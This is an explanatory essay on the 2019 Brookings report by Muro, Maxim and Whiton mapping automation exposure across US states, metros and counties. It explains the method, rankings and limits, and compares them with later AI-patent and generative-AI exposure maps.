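# The geography of automation exposure in the 2019 Brookings report by Muro, Maxim and Whiton

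## What did the 2019 Brookings report measure, and how did it turn job data into maps?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Its effects vary from place to place because places specialize in different work, such as assembling trailers or running a university. *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, by Mark Muro, Robert Maxim and Jacob Whiton, estimates how much of the work existing technology could take over in every US state, county and metro area (a city plus the surrounding counties whose residents commute to it). The Brookings Institution, a nonprofit policy research organization in Washington, published the report on January 24, 2019. About half of it is analysis, which looks back to 1980 and forward to 2030 and beyond, and much of the rest is policy advice.

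Muro was a senior fellow in Brookings' Metropolitan Policy Program, which studies city and regional economies. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, described Maxim and Whiton as researchers when it covered the report. Maxim is now a fellow in the same program and leads its work on Tribal economies, according to Brookings' *Robert Maxim* page. The acknowledgments list the Arconic Foundation, Bank of America, the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership and BioCrossroads, Microsoft, Mario Morino, and Antoine van Agtmael as supporters of the analysis and the program's related work. Microsoft sells automation software, but the numbers behind the maps came from other sources, mainly the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm that advises companies on automation.

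Others had mapped exposure to automation before. The economist Jed Kolko compared Republican- and Democratic-leaning places in 2016, and Morgan Frank and colleagues argued in 2018 that automation would affect small cities more than large ones. Muro, Maxim and Whiton used newer occupational scores and covered the whole country down to the county level.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The calculation starts from an idea that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane developed in the early 2000s. They studied how machines affect work by looking at the tasks people do on the job rather than the skills they bring to it. Economists often lack good data on skills and use schooling or pay instead, which can mislead. A fast-food cashier and a groundskeeper may both have a high school diploma and earn about the same, but their tasks have almost nothing in common, and a machine that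 can do one job may be useless for the other.

In the report, a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which machines can take over. Machines do best at repetitive or well-understood tasks, because someone can write down the rules, while people keep the advantage in work that is new, complicated or unpredictable. The report's automation potential for payroll clerks is 87 percent, which means that already demonstrated technology could do 87 percent of their current work, not that they have an 87 percent chance of losing their jobs.

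What happens to the clerk depends on several factors outside the score, which Muro and colleagues discuss. The remaining tasks may become more valuable because each hour of human work now yields more output. Whether pay also rises depends on how easily other people can move into the job. If technology made doctors and street food vendors equally more productive, doctors would gain more because it takes years to become one. Demand can also grow. In the 1800s, mechanized looms made cloth so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of weavers rose.

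The authors also cite a count by the economist James Bessen. Of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, 232 still exist, and automation explains the disappearance of only one, the elevator operator. This is good evidence that machines rarely eliminate an occupation, but weaker evidence about jobs, since an occupation can still exist after most of the people in it leave.

### From task scores to a local average

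The Brookings report starts with scores from McKinsey's 2017 report *A Future That Works*. McKinsey scored more than 800 occupations on their "technical potential for automation", which is the percentage of an occupation's current tasks that demonstrated technology could perform. Brookings used these scores without re-estimating them.

The second input, a count of workers by occupation and place, comes from EMSI, a company that sells labor-market data. EMSI adds its own estimates to government statistics to reach the detail needed for county-level analysis. It divides employment into 784 occupations, slightly fewer than McKinsey does, so the authors merged some of McKinsey's occupations into broader groups.

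They then took an average for each place, weighted by employment. If *s* is an occupation's share of local jobs and *a* is its automation potential, the place's automation exposure is

*E* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ

with one term for every occupation. Only the shares vary from place to place. The scores stay fixed.

This example applies four of the report's scores to two invented towns. Town A has a packing plant, some shops and a clinic. Town B has fewer packing jobs, more nursing jobs and a software firm.

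| Occupation | Automation potential | Share of jobs, Town A | Adds to A's exposure | Share of jobs, Town B | Adds to B's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging machine operators | 100% | 40% | 40.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| Retail salespersons | 47% | 40% | 18.8 | 30% | 14.1 |
| Registered nurses | 29% | 20% | 5.8 | 30% | 8.7 |
| Application developers | 8% | 0% | 0.0 | 30% | 2.4 |
| **Exposure** | | | **64.6%** | | **35.2%** |

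The report also measures the share of jobs that are high-risk. An occupation counts as high-risk if its automation potential is at least 70 percent, and everyone in it counts equally, whether the score is 71 or 100. Only the packaging operators qualify here, so the high-risk share is 40 percent in Town A and 10 percent in Town B. Town A is therefore four times as exposed as Town B by this measure, but a bit less than twice as exposed by the average.

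Two places can also have the same average but very different shares of high-risk jobs. Imagine a Town C where 34 percent of workers are retail salespersons and 66 percent are nurses. Its average is 35.1 percent, practically the same as Town B's, but it has no high-risk jobs. There are similar cases in the real data. Yuma, Arizona, and Los Angeles both average 45.6 percent, but high-risk jobs make up 18.6 percent of employment in Yuma and 25.4 percent in Los Angeles. Nearly half of Yuma's jobs are in the middle range, between 30 and 70 percent, while Los Angeles has more jobs at both ends. Places with equal averages can therefore face quite different problems, either many jobs that might change by half or a smaller number that machines could mostly take over.

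Anyone quoting the report needs to know which measure a figure comes from. The forward-looking maps all show averages, but the often-repeated statement that a quarter of American jobs face high exposure is based on a high-risk share. The figures relating a metro area's exposure to its residents' education are also high-risk shares.

Muro and colleagues sorted places into five color bands on each map, but the bands differ between maps. On the state map, the three middle bands are one percentage point wide and the top band begins at 47 percent. On the county and metro maps, the middle bands are two points wide and the top band begins at 50 percent. A state averaging 47.5 percent is therefore in the top band, while a metro area with the same average is in the middle one. The narrow state bands are understandable, since all fifty state averages fall between 42.4 and 48.7 percent, even though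 occupations range over nearly the whole scale. The state averages are close because every state has shops, schools and hospitals, and averaging over hundreds of occupations reduces the differences between places. A sharp change of color at a state line may represent a difference of a point or less.

The report's map of the past uses a different measure. For the years since 1980, Muro, Maxim and Whiton followed Autor and the economist David Dorn in classifying each occupation by its main kind of task: routine (rule-bound enough to program), abstract or manual. An occupation counts as either routine or not, with no score in between. They then mapped the share of 1980 jobs in routine occupations across 722 commuting zones, which cover the mainland United States.

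Muro, Maxim and Whiton use different measures for the two eras they compare. Waiters and taxi drivers did little routine work by the older classification, but the authors expect considerable change in both occupations based on McKinsey's scores. They interpret this as technology reaching work it could not reach before, and they may be right. Some of the difference may also come from the change in measure, and the two maps alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

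### What the authors left out, and how it affects the maps

Muro, Maxim and Whiton acknowledge the method's limits, more openly in the methodology chapter than in the summary. The most important limit for geography is that McKinsey's scores are national. A registered nurse gets 29 percent in both Boston and rural Kansas, and an operator at a packing plant that installed robots years ago gets the same score as one at a plant that still packs by hand. All the variation on the maps therefore comes from differences in the mix of jobs, as the authors plainly state. If office clerks in big cities do less routine work than those in small towns, the maps understate the gap between the two. The maps overstate it if the city clerks do more, and the method can't show which is the case.

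The report leaves out local adoption rates for a similar reason. Some regions will surely adopt new machines faster than others, but Muro and colleagues had no data on this that they considered defensible. In their results, automation potential is highest in the lowest-paid occupations, but cheap labor gives employers less reason to buy machines. A low-wage county could therefore have a very high average automation potential and change slowly, while a high-wage city with a lower average automates whatever it can. The size of this effect is an open question, but it probably makes the contrast between poor and rich places look sharper on the map than it would be in practice, at least for a while.

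Even apart from local differences, the authors call their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one". Companies adopt technology late and incompletely because of cost, regulation and practical difficulty. McKinsey estimated that the United States had achieved 18 percent of its "digital potential". If every place fell short of its estimate by the same proportion, the numbers in the map's legend would shrink, but the colors could stay the same. An uneven shortfall would also change how places rank.

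The bound also applies only to the technology that McKinsey considered. Application developers score 8 percent because software demonstrated by 2017 could do little of their work. Better software would raise that score and the exposure of every place that employs many developers. Muro, Maxim and Whiton knew that AI might affect highly paid work in this way. Ten months later, in *What jobs are affected by AI*, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) wrote that it had been hard to get a specific reading of AI's effects on the labor market, and they used a separate measure.

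The maps don't account for new jobs because the calculation covers only the current tasks of current occupations. Muro, Maxim and Whiton cite an estimate that occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. A county shaded dark might gain new work as fast as it loses old tasks, or the new work might appear five hundred miles away, and the map would look the same in both cases. The colors therefore don't show expected job losses, although some press coverage read them roughly that way.

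Muro and colleagues call their 70 percent cut-off "mostly arbitrary" and say that their own statistical tests pointed to a more realistic one between 75 and 85 percent. They kept 70 because other studies used it, beginning with Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 paper on computerization. In an endnote, they add that a new check showed a natural break in the scores just above 70, which gives the cut-off some support but does not fit well with the other tests. Frey and Osborne's 70 percent was also a probability that computers could take over a whole occupation, while the Brookings figure is a share of tasks, so a sensible cut-off on one scale may not be sensible on the other.

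Changing the 70 percent cut-off for high-risk jobs would change every high-risk figure but not the maps of averages. Delivery drivers, at 78 percent, count as high-risk with a cut-off of 70 or 75 but not 80. Nationally, about 25 percent of jobs are above 70 percent and only 4 percent are above 90. A higher cut-off would lower the high-risk figures most in places with many jobs just above 70, so the ranking of places could also change.

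Finally, the maps combine job counts from 2016 with technology from about 2017, so they don't match a single date, and the report often refers to exposure "by 2030". But McKinsey expected the full technical potential to arrive between 2040 and 2050, and full adoption no earlier than 2065, after allowing for economic and social obstacles. Muro and colleagues found this slow timetable encouraging because it would leave time to train young people for less exposed work. It also makes the maps harder to use as forecasts, because industries move and local economies change over four or five decades, while each county's color depends on the jobs it had in 2016.

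## Which states, metros and counties were most and least exposed, and why?

Indiana had the highest automation exposure of any state in 2016, at 48.7 percent, followed by Kentucky at 48.4. New York had the lowest, at 42.4 percent, and Massachusetts was next at 42.9. The national figure was 46 percent. These percentages are the share of the average worker's tasks that existing technology could do.

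Muro and colleagues call this variation "relatively narrow", and a ranking makes it look wider than it is. Half of the states, from Ohio (13th) to Illinois (37th), fall within 1.6 percentage points of one another. Michigan, Missouri, Maine, Louisiana and Texas, ranked 21st to 25th, all average 46.5 percent. The occupational scores behind these averages are probably not precise enough to tell such states apart.

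The share of high-risk jobs varied more between states than average exposure did. It was 29.0 percent in Indiana and 20.3 percent in New York, so Indiana's share was about 43 percent higher, although its average exposure was only about 15 percent higher.

### How well the Heartland label fits

Muro and colleagues conclude that automation will be most disruptive in the Heartland. They took the label from the Walton Family Foundation's *Perspectives on Defining the American Heartland* (2018), which applies it to 19 states stretching from Ohio west to the Dakotas and south to Louisiana and Alabama. The average share of tasks exposed to automation was 47 percent in these states and 45 percent in the rest of the country.

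The Heartland's boundary has little to do with automation. *The American Heartland is doing better than prevailing narratives*, by Ross DeVol, explains that the foundation left out the original 13 colonies and the Intermountain West. The foundation also left out West Virginia because the state was once part of Virginia. DeVol concedes that Texas has a good case for inclusion.

The Heartland claim is true on average, but it is a poor guide to any particular state. The boundary fits the exposure figures fairly well, given how it was drawn. Fourteen of the 19 Heartland states are among the 20 most exposed. The other six in the top 20 are Nevada (fifth), Wyoming (eighth), Montana, West Virginia and the two Carolinas. Michigan, perhaps the state people most associate with factory robots, is 21st. Illinois is 37th and Minnesota is 40th, with an exposure of 45.0 percent, slightly below California's.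 Illinois and Minnesota each have a very large metro area that is less exposed than the state as a whole (45.3 percent in Chicago and 43.9 percent in Minneapolis-St. Paul).

### Counties and the effect of size

Exposure ranges from 31.6 to 64.4 percent across counties, a range about five times as wide as the one across states. The county map shows the highest exposure in northern Ohio, Indiana, Wisconsin and the Upper South, and in rural counties in the Intermountain West with large mines. Muro and colleagues single out Elkhart and LaGrange counties in northern Indiana and Hart County in Kentucky, where manufacturing and transportation employ at least half of all workers.

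Exposure generally falls as population rises. It averages 50 percent in rural areas, 48 percent in metro areas with fewer than 250,000 people, and less in larger metro areas. About three-quarters of metro counties are less exposed than the median rural county.

Counties whose communities have fewer than 2,500 people are an exception to the pattern, because they are less exposed than somewhat larger rural counties. Muro and colleagues don't say why. Part of the reason may be that these places have too few people to staff a factory or support several chain restaurants, the kinds of workplaces that raise a county's average exposure.

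Size also matters because of job growth, which the exposure figures leave out. VentureBeat's coverage of the report noted that big technology centers such as San Francisco, Seattle and Austin had been adding jobs and businesses faster than small and mid-sized cities. A small metro area could therefore lose work to machines while new work appeared elsewhere and national employment figures still looked healthy.

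### The most and least exposed metro areas

Muro and colleagues ranked all 381 metro areas, and the table shows a selection.

| Metro area | Rank of 381 | Automation exposure | High-risk share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton, Georgia | 1 | 56.0% | 42.1% |
| Kokomo, Indiana | 2 | 54.7% | 38.2% |
| Elkhart-Goshen, Indiana | 3 | 54.6% | 36.0% |
| Hickory, North Carolina | 4 | 52.6% | 35.0% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 65 | 49.0% | 29.7% |
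| Las Vegas, Nevada | 113 | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| Detroit, Michigan | 302 | 45.4% | 24.7% |
| McAllen, Texas | 344 | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| Brownsville, Texas | 369 | 42.9% | 21.3% |
| New York | 377 | 42.2% | 20.5% |
| San Jose, California | 379 | 40.4% | 18.6% |
| Washington, D.C. | 380 | 39.8% | 17.7% |
| California-Lexington Park, Maryland | 381 | 39.1% | 18.5% |

Toledo is the most exposed of the 100 largest metro areas, though 64 smaller ones are more exposed. Its exposure is 50 percent in the report's text, a figure VentureBeat repeated, but 49.0 percent in the appendix. Washington, the least exposed of the 100 largest, is a little over nine percentage points lower than Toledo.

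Exposure can vary widely within a state. Dalton, the most exposed metro area, is in Georgia, which ranks only 34th among the states because Atlanta's exposure is only 44.7 percent. In Alabama, exposure is 51.5 percent in Gadsden and 42.4 percent in Huntsville, a center of rocket and army research. That 9.1-point gap is wider than the one between Indiana and New York State. Indiana is the most exposed state, but exposure in its capital, Indianapolis, is 45.9 percent, just under the national average.

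A small place can also have low exposure if its main employer is a university or a government. California-Lexington Park, one of the least exposed metros, is a small area beside a naval air station in southern Maryland. Muro and colleagues also mention university towns such as Charlottesville, Virginia (43.4 percent), and Ithaca, New York (44.4), and small state capitals such as Bismarck, North Dakota (43.6), and Santa Fe, New Mexico (44.0). By comparison, Dallas, Houston and Miami are all slightly above 46 percent.

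### Which industries raise exposure

Industry scores explain much of this. Each score is an average across all the occupations in an industry, from the shop floor to the head office.

| Industry | Automation potential |
|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | 73% |
| Manufacturing | 59% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 58% |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 57% |
| Retail trade | 53% |
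| Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction | 51% |
| Finance and insurance | 42% |
| Government | 37% |
| Health care and social assistance | 36% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 34% |
| Educational services | 27% |

An industry makes average exposure differ between places only if its share of jobs varies. Accommodation and food services has by far the highest score, but there are restaurants everywhere, so it raises the average by a similar amount in most places. Muro and colleagues give this as one reason the states' averages are so close together. Manufacturing has a lower score but is much less evenly distributed, so it probably explains more of the difference between places.

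In Dalton, a carpet-making center, for example, production workers held 17,270 of 68,310 jobs in May 2016, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was 25 percent of employment, 3.9 times the national share. Production occupations have an average automation potential of 79 percent, which is higher than the average for manufacturing as a whole because the industry also employs engineers, managers and salespeople. A rough calculation suggests that Dalton's larger share of production workers accounts for about two-thirds of the ten-point gap between its exposure and the national average. Restaurants can't explain the gap, since food preparation and serving jobs were only about half as common in Dalton as nationally.

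Restaurants and hotels are probably why Nevada ranks fifth among the states and Las Vegas ranks fifth among the 100 largest metro areas. Two other resorts, Myrtle Beach in South Carolina and Ocean City in New Jersey, have almost the same exposure as Las Vegas. But output per worker in accommodation and food services fell by 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2016, while it grew by 2.9 percent a year in manufacturing. Hotels and restaurants had apparently automated little by then, so their high exposure score was more speculative than the one for factories.

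Detroit still builds cars, but its exposure is 45.4 percent, below the national average and 57th among the 100 largest metro areas. Carmakers also design cars and run their businesses there, and exposure averages only 19 percent in engineering occupations and 23 percent in management occupations. An area with both an industry's plants and its head offices can therefore have ordinary exposure, while a smaller city with only the plants has very high exposure. Kokomo, which makes car parts, is much closer to a city with only the plants.

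### Education and its exceptions

The report's other main explanation is education. Workers without a bachelor's degree have jobs with an average automation potential of 49 percent, compared with 29 percent for graduates. About 29 percent of non-graduates are in high-risk jobs, compared with only 6 percent of graduates.

States where fewer adults have a degree tend to be more exposed to automation. Exposure is above 47 percent in Kentucky, Arkansas, Alabama and Mississippi, where fewer than a quarter of adults have a degree, and below 44 percent in Massachusetts, Maryland and Connecticut, where more than 38 percent do. Among the 100 largest metro areas, Washington, D.C., has the highest share of graduates, at 50.2 percent, and the lowest exposure.

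Muro and colleagues give two reasons for this. Education prepares people for complex work with other people, and it helps both individuals and cities adapt to shocks. The second reason may well be true, but it concerns what happens after automation, so it can't explain differences in exposure, which depend only on the current mix of jobs.

Graduates and non-graduates differ in exposure by 20 points, so if education were all that mattered, every ten extra percentage points of graduates would lower a place's exposure by about two points. Stockton, California, has 33.5 points fewer graduates than Washington, so its exposure should be about 6.7 points higher, which is reasonably close to the actual difference of 8.5 points. The Heartland had 4.5 points fewer graduates than the rest of the country in 2016, according to figures DeVol published with Brookings. That would account for about one point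 of the two-point gap in exposure.

The rule predicts exposure poorly in McAllen, on the Texas border. Exposure there is 44.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent in Stockton, even though the two places have similarly low shares of adults with a degree (18.3 percent and 16.7 percent). In Brownsville, near McAllen, exposure is 42.9 percent, almost the same as in San Francisco.

Muro and colleagues don't discuss these two border cities, but their occupational scores suggest a possible explanation. Some jobs that require little schooling are hard to automate. Home health aides score 11 percent and housekeepers 18 percent, because they work in homes and hotel rooms, where conditions are hard to predict. A city with many such jobs can have low exposure despite having few graduates, though its wages would also be low.

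Bakersfield, California, has the smallest share of graduates of the 100 largest metro areas, 16.3 percent, but 23.2 percent of its jobs are high-risk, the same share as in Seattle. It is an exception on this measure only, as its average exposure is 46.9 percent, well above Seattle's 43.6. Bakersfield is in a farming region, and farm occupations have an average exposure of 56 percent, which is high but below the cut-off for high-risk jobs.

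The report's text also overstates the effect of education when it describes metro areas such as Stockton, Lakeland and Las Vegas as having up to twice as large a share of high-risk jobs as Washington and San Jose. In the appendix figures, the largest of these ratios is about 1.6. Education still predicts exposure well in most large cities, but mainly because it is correlated with the kinds of jobs a city has.

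### A high rate is not a large number

These figures are all rates, and the places with the highest rates are mostly small. Dalton had 68,310 jobs, so its high-risk rate of 42.1 percent comes to about 29,000 jobs. The New York metro area had a much lower rate, 20.5 percent, but it had roughly nine million jobs in 2016, so about 1.8 million were high-risk, more than sixty times as many as in Dalton. These counts are approximate because the employment figures and the rates come from different datasets, but no plausible correction would reverse the comparison. At New York's rate, any metro area with more than about 140,000 jobs has more high-risk jobs than Dalton.

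A national retraining program that went only to the places with the highest shares of high-risk jobs would miss most of the people in those jobs. For a local economy, the share matters more than the number. If a third of all high-risk jobs disappeared, Dalton would lose 14 percent of its employment and New York about 7 percent, and a laid-off worker in New York would have far more employers to apply to.

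### Where routine work was in 1980, and what happened next

Muro and colleagues compared these results with the geography of routine work in 1980, just before the personal computer spread. The share of jobs in routine occupations then ranged from 18.1 to 38.9 percent across commuting zones, or local labor markets. Detroit (37.7 percent), Greensboro, North Carolina (37.6 percent), and Providence, Rhode Island (37.0 percent) were near the top. The zones with the most routine work also had the most manufacturing.

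But New York, San Francisco and Washington also ranked high because they had many clerks, whose work followed rules as explicit as those on an assembly line. New York and San Francisco also still had some factories. Las Vegas specialized in tourism, Raleigh in education and health, and Houston in energy and construction, so they had relatively little routine work.

Computers then made routine work much cheaper to automate. The country still added 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016, but the kind of work available to people without a college education changed. In places that had depended on routine jobs, many of these people moved into low-paid services such as cleaning, food service, security and home care. The share of workers without a college education in such jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points in New York, San Francisco, Washington, Chicago, Pittsburgh and Winston-Salem, but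 by only about 4 points in Las Vegas, Raleigh and Modesto, California.

This suggests that automation changed local economies, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that cheap imports hit many of the same places, and routine work is also the easiest kind to move abroad. Las Vegas was already a tourist city in 1980, so it also changed less because many of its less-educated workers were probably in service jobs to begin with.

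Metro areas that all had a lot of routine work in 1980 differed widely in their exposure to automation by 2016. Greensboro and Winston-Salem were still among the six most exposed of the 100 largest metro areas, while New York, San Francisco and Washington were among the seven least exposed. Las Vegas and Modesto went from little routine work to high exposure, though part of that shift may come from the change of measure between the two periods.

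Muro and colleagues expected the big coastal cities to have an easier time in the next round of automation because professional, business and financial services, along with large hospitals and universities, had replaced their clerical and factory work. Average exposure is 14 percent in business and financial occupations, the lowest of the report's 22 occupational groups, and 18 percent in education occupations. Low-paid service work had also grown in these cities, so the gains had not reached everyone. Exposure in New York, San Francisco and Washington was between about 40 and 43 percent, moderately below the national figure of 46 percent.

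They did not expect the same relief for the manufacturing belt from the Great Lakes to the Gulf of Mexico. Muro told VentureBeat that many places still had large numbers of vulnerable production workers, although people often assume that factories have finished automating and that services are next. The forecast for the coasts was less certain because it depended on professional work remaining hard to automate. Muro and colleagues cited unfinished research by the economist Michael Webb suggesting that AI might change that.

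## Does the map hold for newer AI, and has it predicted what happened?

Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017) had already found much the same pattern in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*. They estimated the effect of automation on 380 US metro areas from the jobs people held there in 2014. Muro and colleagues cite the 2018 journal version. The formula has the same form as the Brookings average but uses Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of McKinsey's task scores. On these scores, automation would change or eliminate between half and three-quarters of the jobs in every city.

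The expected impact fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in city size. The correlation was −0.53, so size accounts for about 28 percent of the variation between cities. Frank and colleagues then repeated the calculation with more conservative scores from an OECD study, in which 9 percent of jobs were at risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Small cities still had a higher expected impact, but the slope shrank to 1.24 points and the correlation to −0.26, so size accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation. The direction of the result seems solid, but its strength depends a lot on which scores are used.

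Large cities did better mainly because of their technical jobs. A city ten times as large as another has roughly 25 times as many people in highly specialized occupations such as mathematician and chemist, but only about 9 times as many in entertainment and service jobs. Small cities also have relatively more cashiers and fewer software developers. Frank and colleagues calculate that the occupational scores would have to be wrong by more than 50 percent before the advantage of large cities vanished. Scattered errors therefore probably don't matter much, but an error that affects a whole class of occupations might. If technical work is easy to automate, both this study and the Brookings report would be wrong about big cities.

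### Scores from AI patents

In November 2019, Muro, Whiton and Maxim tried to separate AI from other kinds of automation, using scores that Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, had built from the wording of patents. Webb used an algorithm to extract some 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease" and "recognize aircraft", from 16,400 AI patents. Webb then did the same with the task descriptions in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. An occupation scores high if its frequent and important tasks match pairs that are common in AI patents.

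A score of 0 is average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above it. Market research analysts score 3.03, computer programmers 1.96, registered nurses 0.44 and restaurant cooks −1.37. These scores are relative, so unlike automation potential, they don't measure the share of tasks a machine could do. They also don't show whether AI would help workers or replace them.

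The two Brookings reports of 2019 agree about some groups of occupations and differ sharply about others.

| Occupational group | Automation potential (January 2019) | AI score (November 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 |
| Production | 79% | 0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 56% | 1.48 |
| Computer and mathematical | 37% | 1.04 |
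| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 0.86 |
| Business and financial operations | 14% | 0.64 |

Food preparation fell from the top of the 22 groups to the bottom, and Nevada fell with it, from fifth in January to second from last in November, ahead of only Hawaii. Brookings used Nevada as its case study when it put the scores on an interactive map in May 2020. Washington State rose from 42nd to fifth, which Muro and colleagues attributed to technology and advanced manufacturing around Seattle. Rural places now scored lower than big cities, and San Jose had the highest score of the 100 largest metro areas, at 0.20. That score is modest compared with those for single occupations because, as in the January report, places differ much less than occupations do.

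Production work scored high on both measures, so the rankings of many manufacturing areas changed little. Indiana and Kentucky ranked first and second among the states in both reports. Louisville (0.08) and Greensboro (0.07) were among the top ten large metro areas both times, and Elkhart and Dalton had the two highest AI scores among metro areas of any size.

The reversal is therefore partial, and it doesn't split neatly between factory areas and everywhere else. Of the nine metro areas with the highest automation exposure in January, Dalton, Elkhart and Hickory stayed in the top 20 for AI exposure in November. Kokomo, which had been second, dropped below 230th, as did Grand Island in Nebraska, Gettysburg in Pennsylvania and Harrisonburg in Virginia. Manufacturing probably covers too many different jobs for its share of employment to predict how a place will score on AI. New York State had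 the lowest automation exposure of any state in January and was still near the bottom in November, with an AI score of −0.07.

Muro and colleagues conceded that past analyses, including their own, had "likely obscured AI's distinctive impact" by combining robotics, software and AI in one measure. Experts knew far more about robots and ordinary software than about machine learning, so their judgments mostly reflected those older technologies. The January map is better read as showing exposure to robots and ordinary software, even though the report's title includes "artificial intelligence".

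The patent scores have weaknesses too. The November report lists customer service, office and phone workers among those AI was already replacing, but office and administrative support as a whole scores below average. The report also gives recruiting as an example of work AI was taking over, but human resources specialists score −0.21. Matching phrases is a crude way to find out what a technology can do, and the patent filings all predate ChatGPT.

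### Generative AI and the "exactly opposite" claim

In February 2025, Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder mapped exposure to generative AI, meaning systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produce text, code and images, in the Brookings report *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ*. They used OpenAI's ratings of how far generative AI could affect the tasks in each occupation. They matched 738 occupations to government employment data and combined the ratings with local job counts, much as Muro, Maxim and Whiton had done with McKinsey's scores.

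In San Jose, 43 percent of workers could have half or more of their tasks changed by generative AI, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. The share averages 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere. Counties within the same state can differ much more. In California, the share is 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose, and 26.7 percent in rural Mono County, in the Sierra Nevada.

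These percentages may not be shares of workers. Brookings describes multiplying each occupation's average rating by local employment and adding up the results, which gives a share of workers only if each original rating is a yes or a no. If the ratings are graded, "43 percent of workers" is actually an average level of exposure, like the main figure in the January 2019 report. The ranking of places would mean much the same either way.

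Brookings concludes that the geography of AI exposure will be "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation. It illustrates the contrast with eight metro areas, five with high exposure to generative AI and three with low exposure. The table compares them on all three maps, with ranks among the 100 largest metro areas in parentheses.

| Metro area | Automation exposure, January 2019 | AI score, November 2019 | Generative AI exposure, 2025 |
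|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 40.4% (99th) | 0.20 (1st) | High (43%) |
| San Francisco | 42.8% (94th) | 0.04 (22nd) | High |
| Durham, North Carolina | 42.4% (97th) | 0.05 (12th) | High |
| New York | 42.2% (98th) | −0.05 (81st) | High |
| Washington, D.C. | 39.8% (100th) | 0.04 (18th) | High |
| Las Vegas | 48.2% (5th) | −0.16 (98th) | Low (31%) |
| Toledo, Ohio | 49.0% (1st) | 0.03 (32nd) | Low |
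| Fort Wayne, Indiana | 48.9% (not in the 100) | 0.05 (not in the 100) | Low |

All eight did switch sides between January 2019 and 2025, and San Jose and Las Vegas come close to trading places.

The patent scores fit the claim less well. Toledo and Fort Wayne scored about the same as San Francisco and Washington in November 2019, and New York scored below all four. So the geography of AI exposure depends on the kind of AI. Patents from the 2010s covered much machine vision and process control, which are useful in factories, while OpenAI's ratings cover systems that work mainly with language and code.

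"Exactly" also overstates what the 2025 map shows. Eight examples chosen to show a contrast can't establish that the whole ranking reversed, and some kinds of work don't reverse. Clerical jobs had an automation potential of 60 percent in January 2019, and Brookings includes clerical work and customer service among the jobs that generative AI puts at risk. A city full of call centers and back offices could therefore be highly exposed on both maps. Home care and cleaning had low automation potential, and chatbots can't do them either. McAllen, which probably has many such jobs, was 79th of the 100 largest metro areas in January 2019 and last in November. It is unlikely to be a center of exposure to generative AI.

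A fairer claim is that exposure went from low to high in the big technology and professional cities, and from high to low in tourist cities and many factory cities.

### What robots can do in factories now

The low exposure of factory cities on the 2025 map also depends on the assumption that AI can't do manual work. Brookings wrote that generative AI was "currently not equipped" for such work in manufacturing, and expected the places that earlier automation had hit hardest to be the most insulated from AI's risks. That assumption is reasonable for chatbots but less safe for AI that controls robots, which developers have since improved a lot.

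On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a system that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable model of this type. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

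This was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or whether they kept pace with the line. A failure rate of one in 25 would be a serious problem in a plant that handles thousands of parts a day. According to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 percent, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 percent. The earlier model managed 0, 29 and 0 percent on the same tasks, and that pace of improvement is perhaps more important here than the current success rates.

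Carmakers are likely to be early users of AI-driven robots. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would combine its Atlas humanoid robot with Google DeepMind's models to do industrial work, starting in the car industry. This could affect Detroit, Kokomo and the many smaller places in Indiana, Ohio and Kentucky that supply car plants.

Better robots would barely change the January 2019 map, because McKinsey had already rated most production work as automatable. They would make it more plausible that factories will automate that work, and sooner. The 2025 map's ratings, however, leave out physical work that a robot might do, so a low figure for Toledo on that map is evidence that chatbots will have limited effects there, not that AI in general will.

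### Testing the map against what happened

None of this shows whether the January 2019 map predicted anything. Frank and colleagues used jobs from 2014, the January report used jobs from 2016 and the November report used jobs from 2017, and all three measure only exposure. Agreement between two exposure maps is evidence about the scores and the mix of jobs, not about later events. Brookings blurs this distinction in 2025 when it says that small, less-educated communities "encountered much more disruption" from earlier automation. It cites its own mapping, which measured what machines could do, not what employers did with them. The January report's comparison with 1980 comes closer to a test, but it concerns an earlier wave of technology and uses a different measure.

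Researchers could test the map directly by checking whether jobs, pay or the content of work changed more in places with higher exposure in 2016. The pandemic makes this difficult because in 2020 it closed hotels and restaurants, which belong to the industry with the highest automation potential. A simple before-and-after comparison would count pandemic job losses in Las Vegas as effects of automation. Starting the comparison after hotels had reopened would help, as would comparing occupations with different scores within the same industry and city. Researchers would also have to allow for trends under way before 2019, since many factory towns were already losing jobs to imports.

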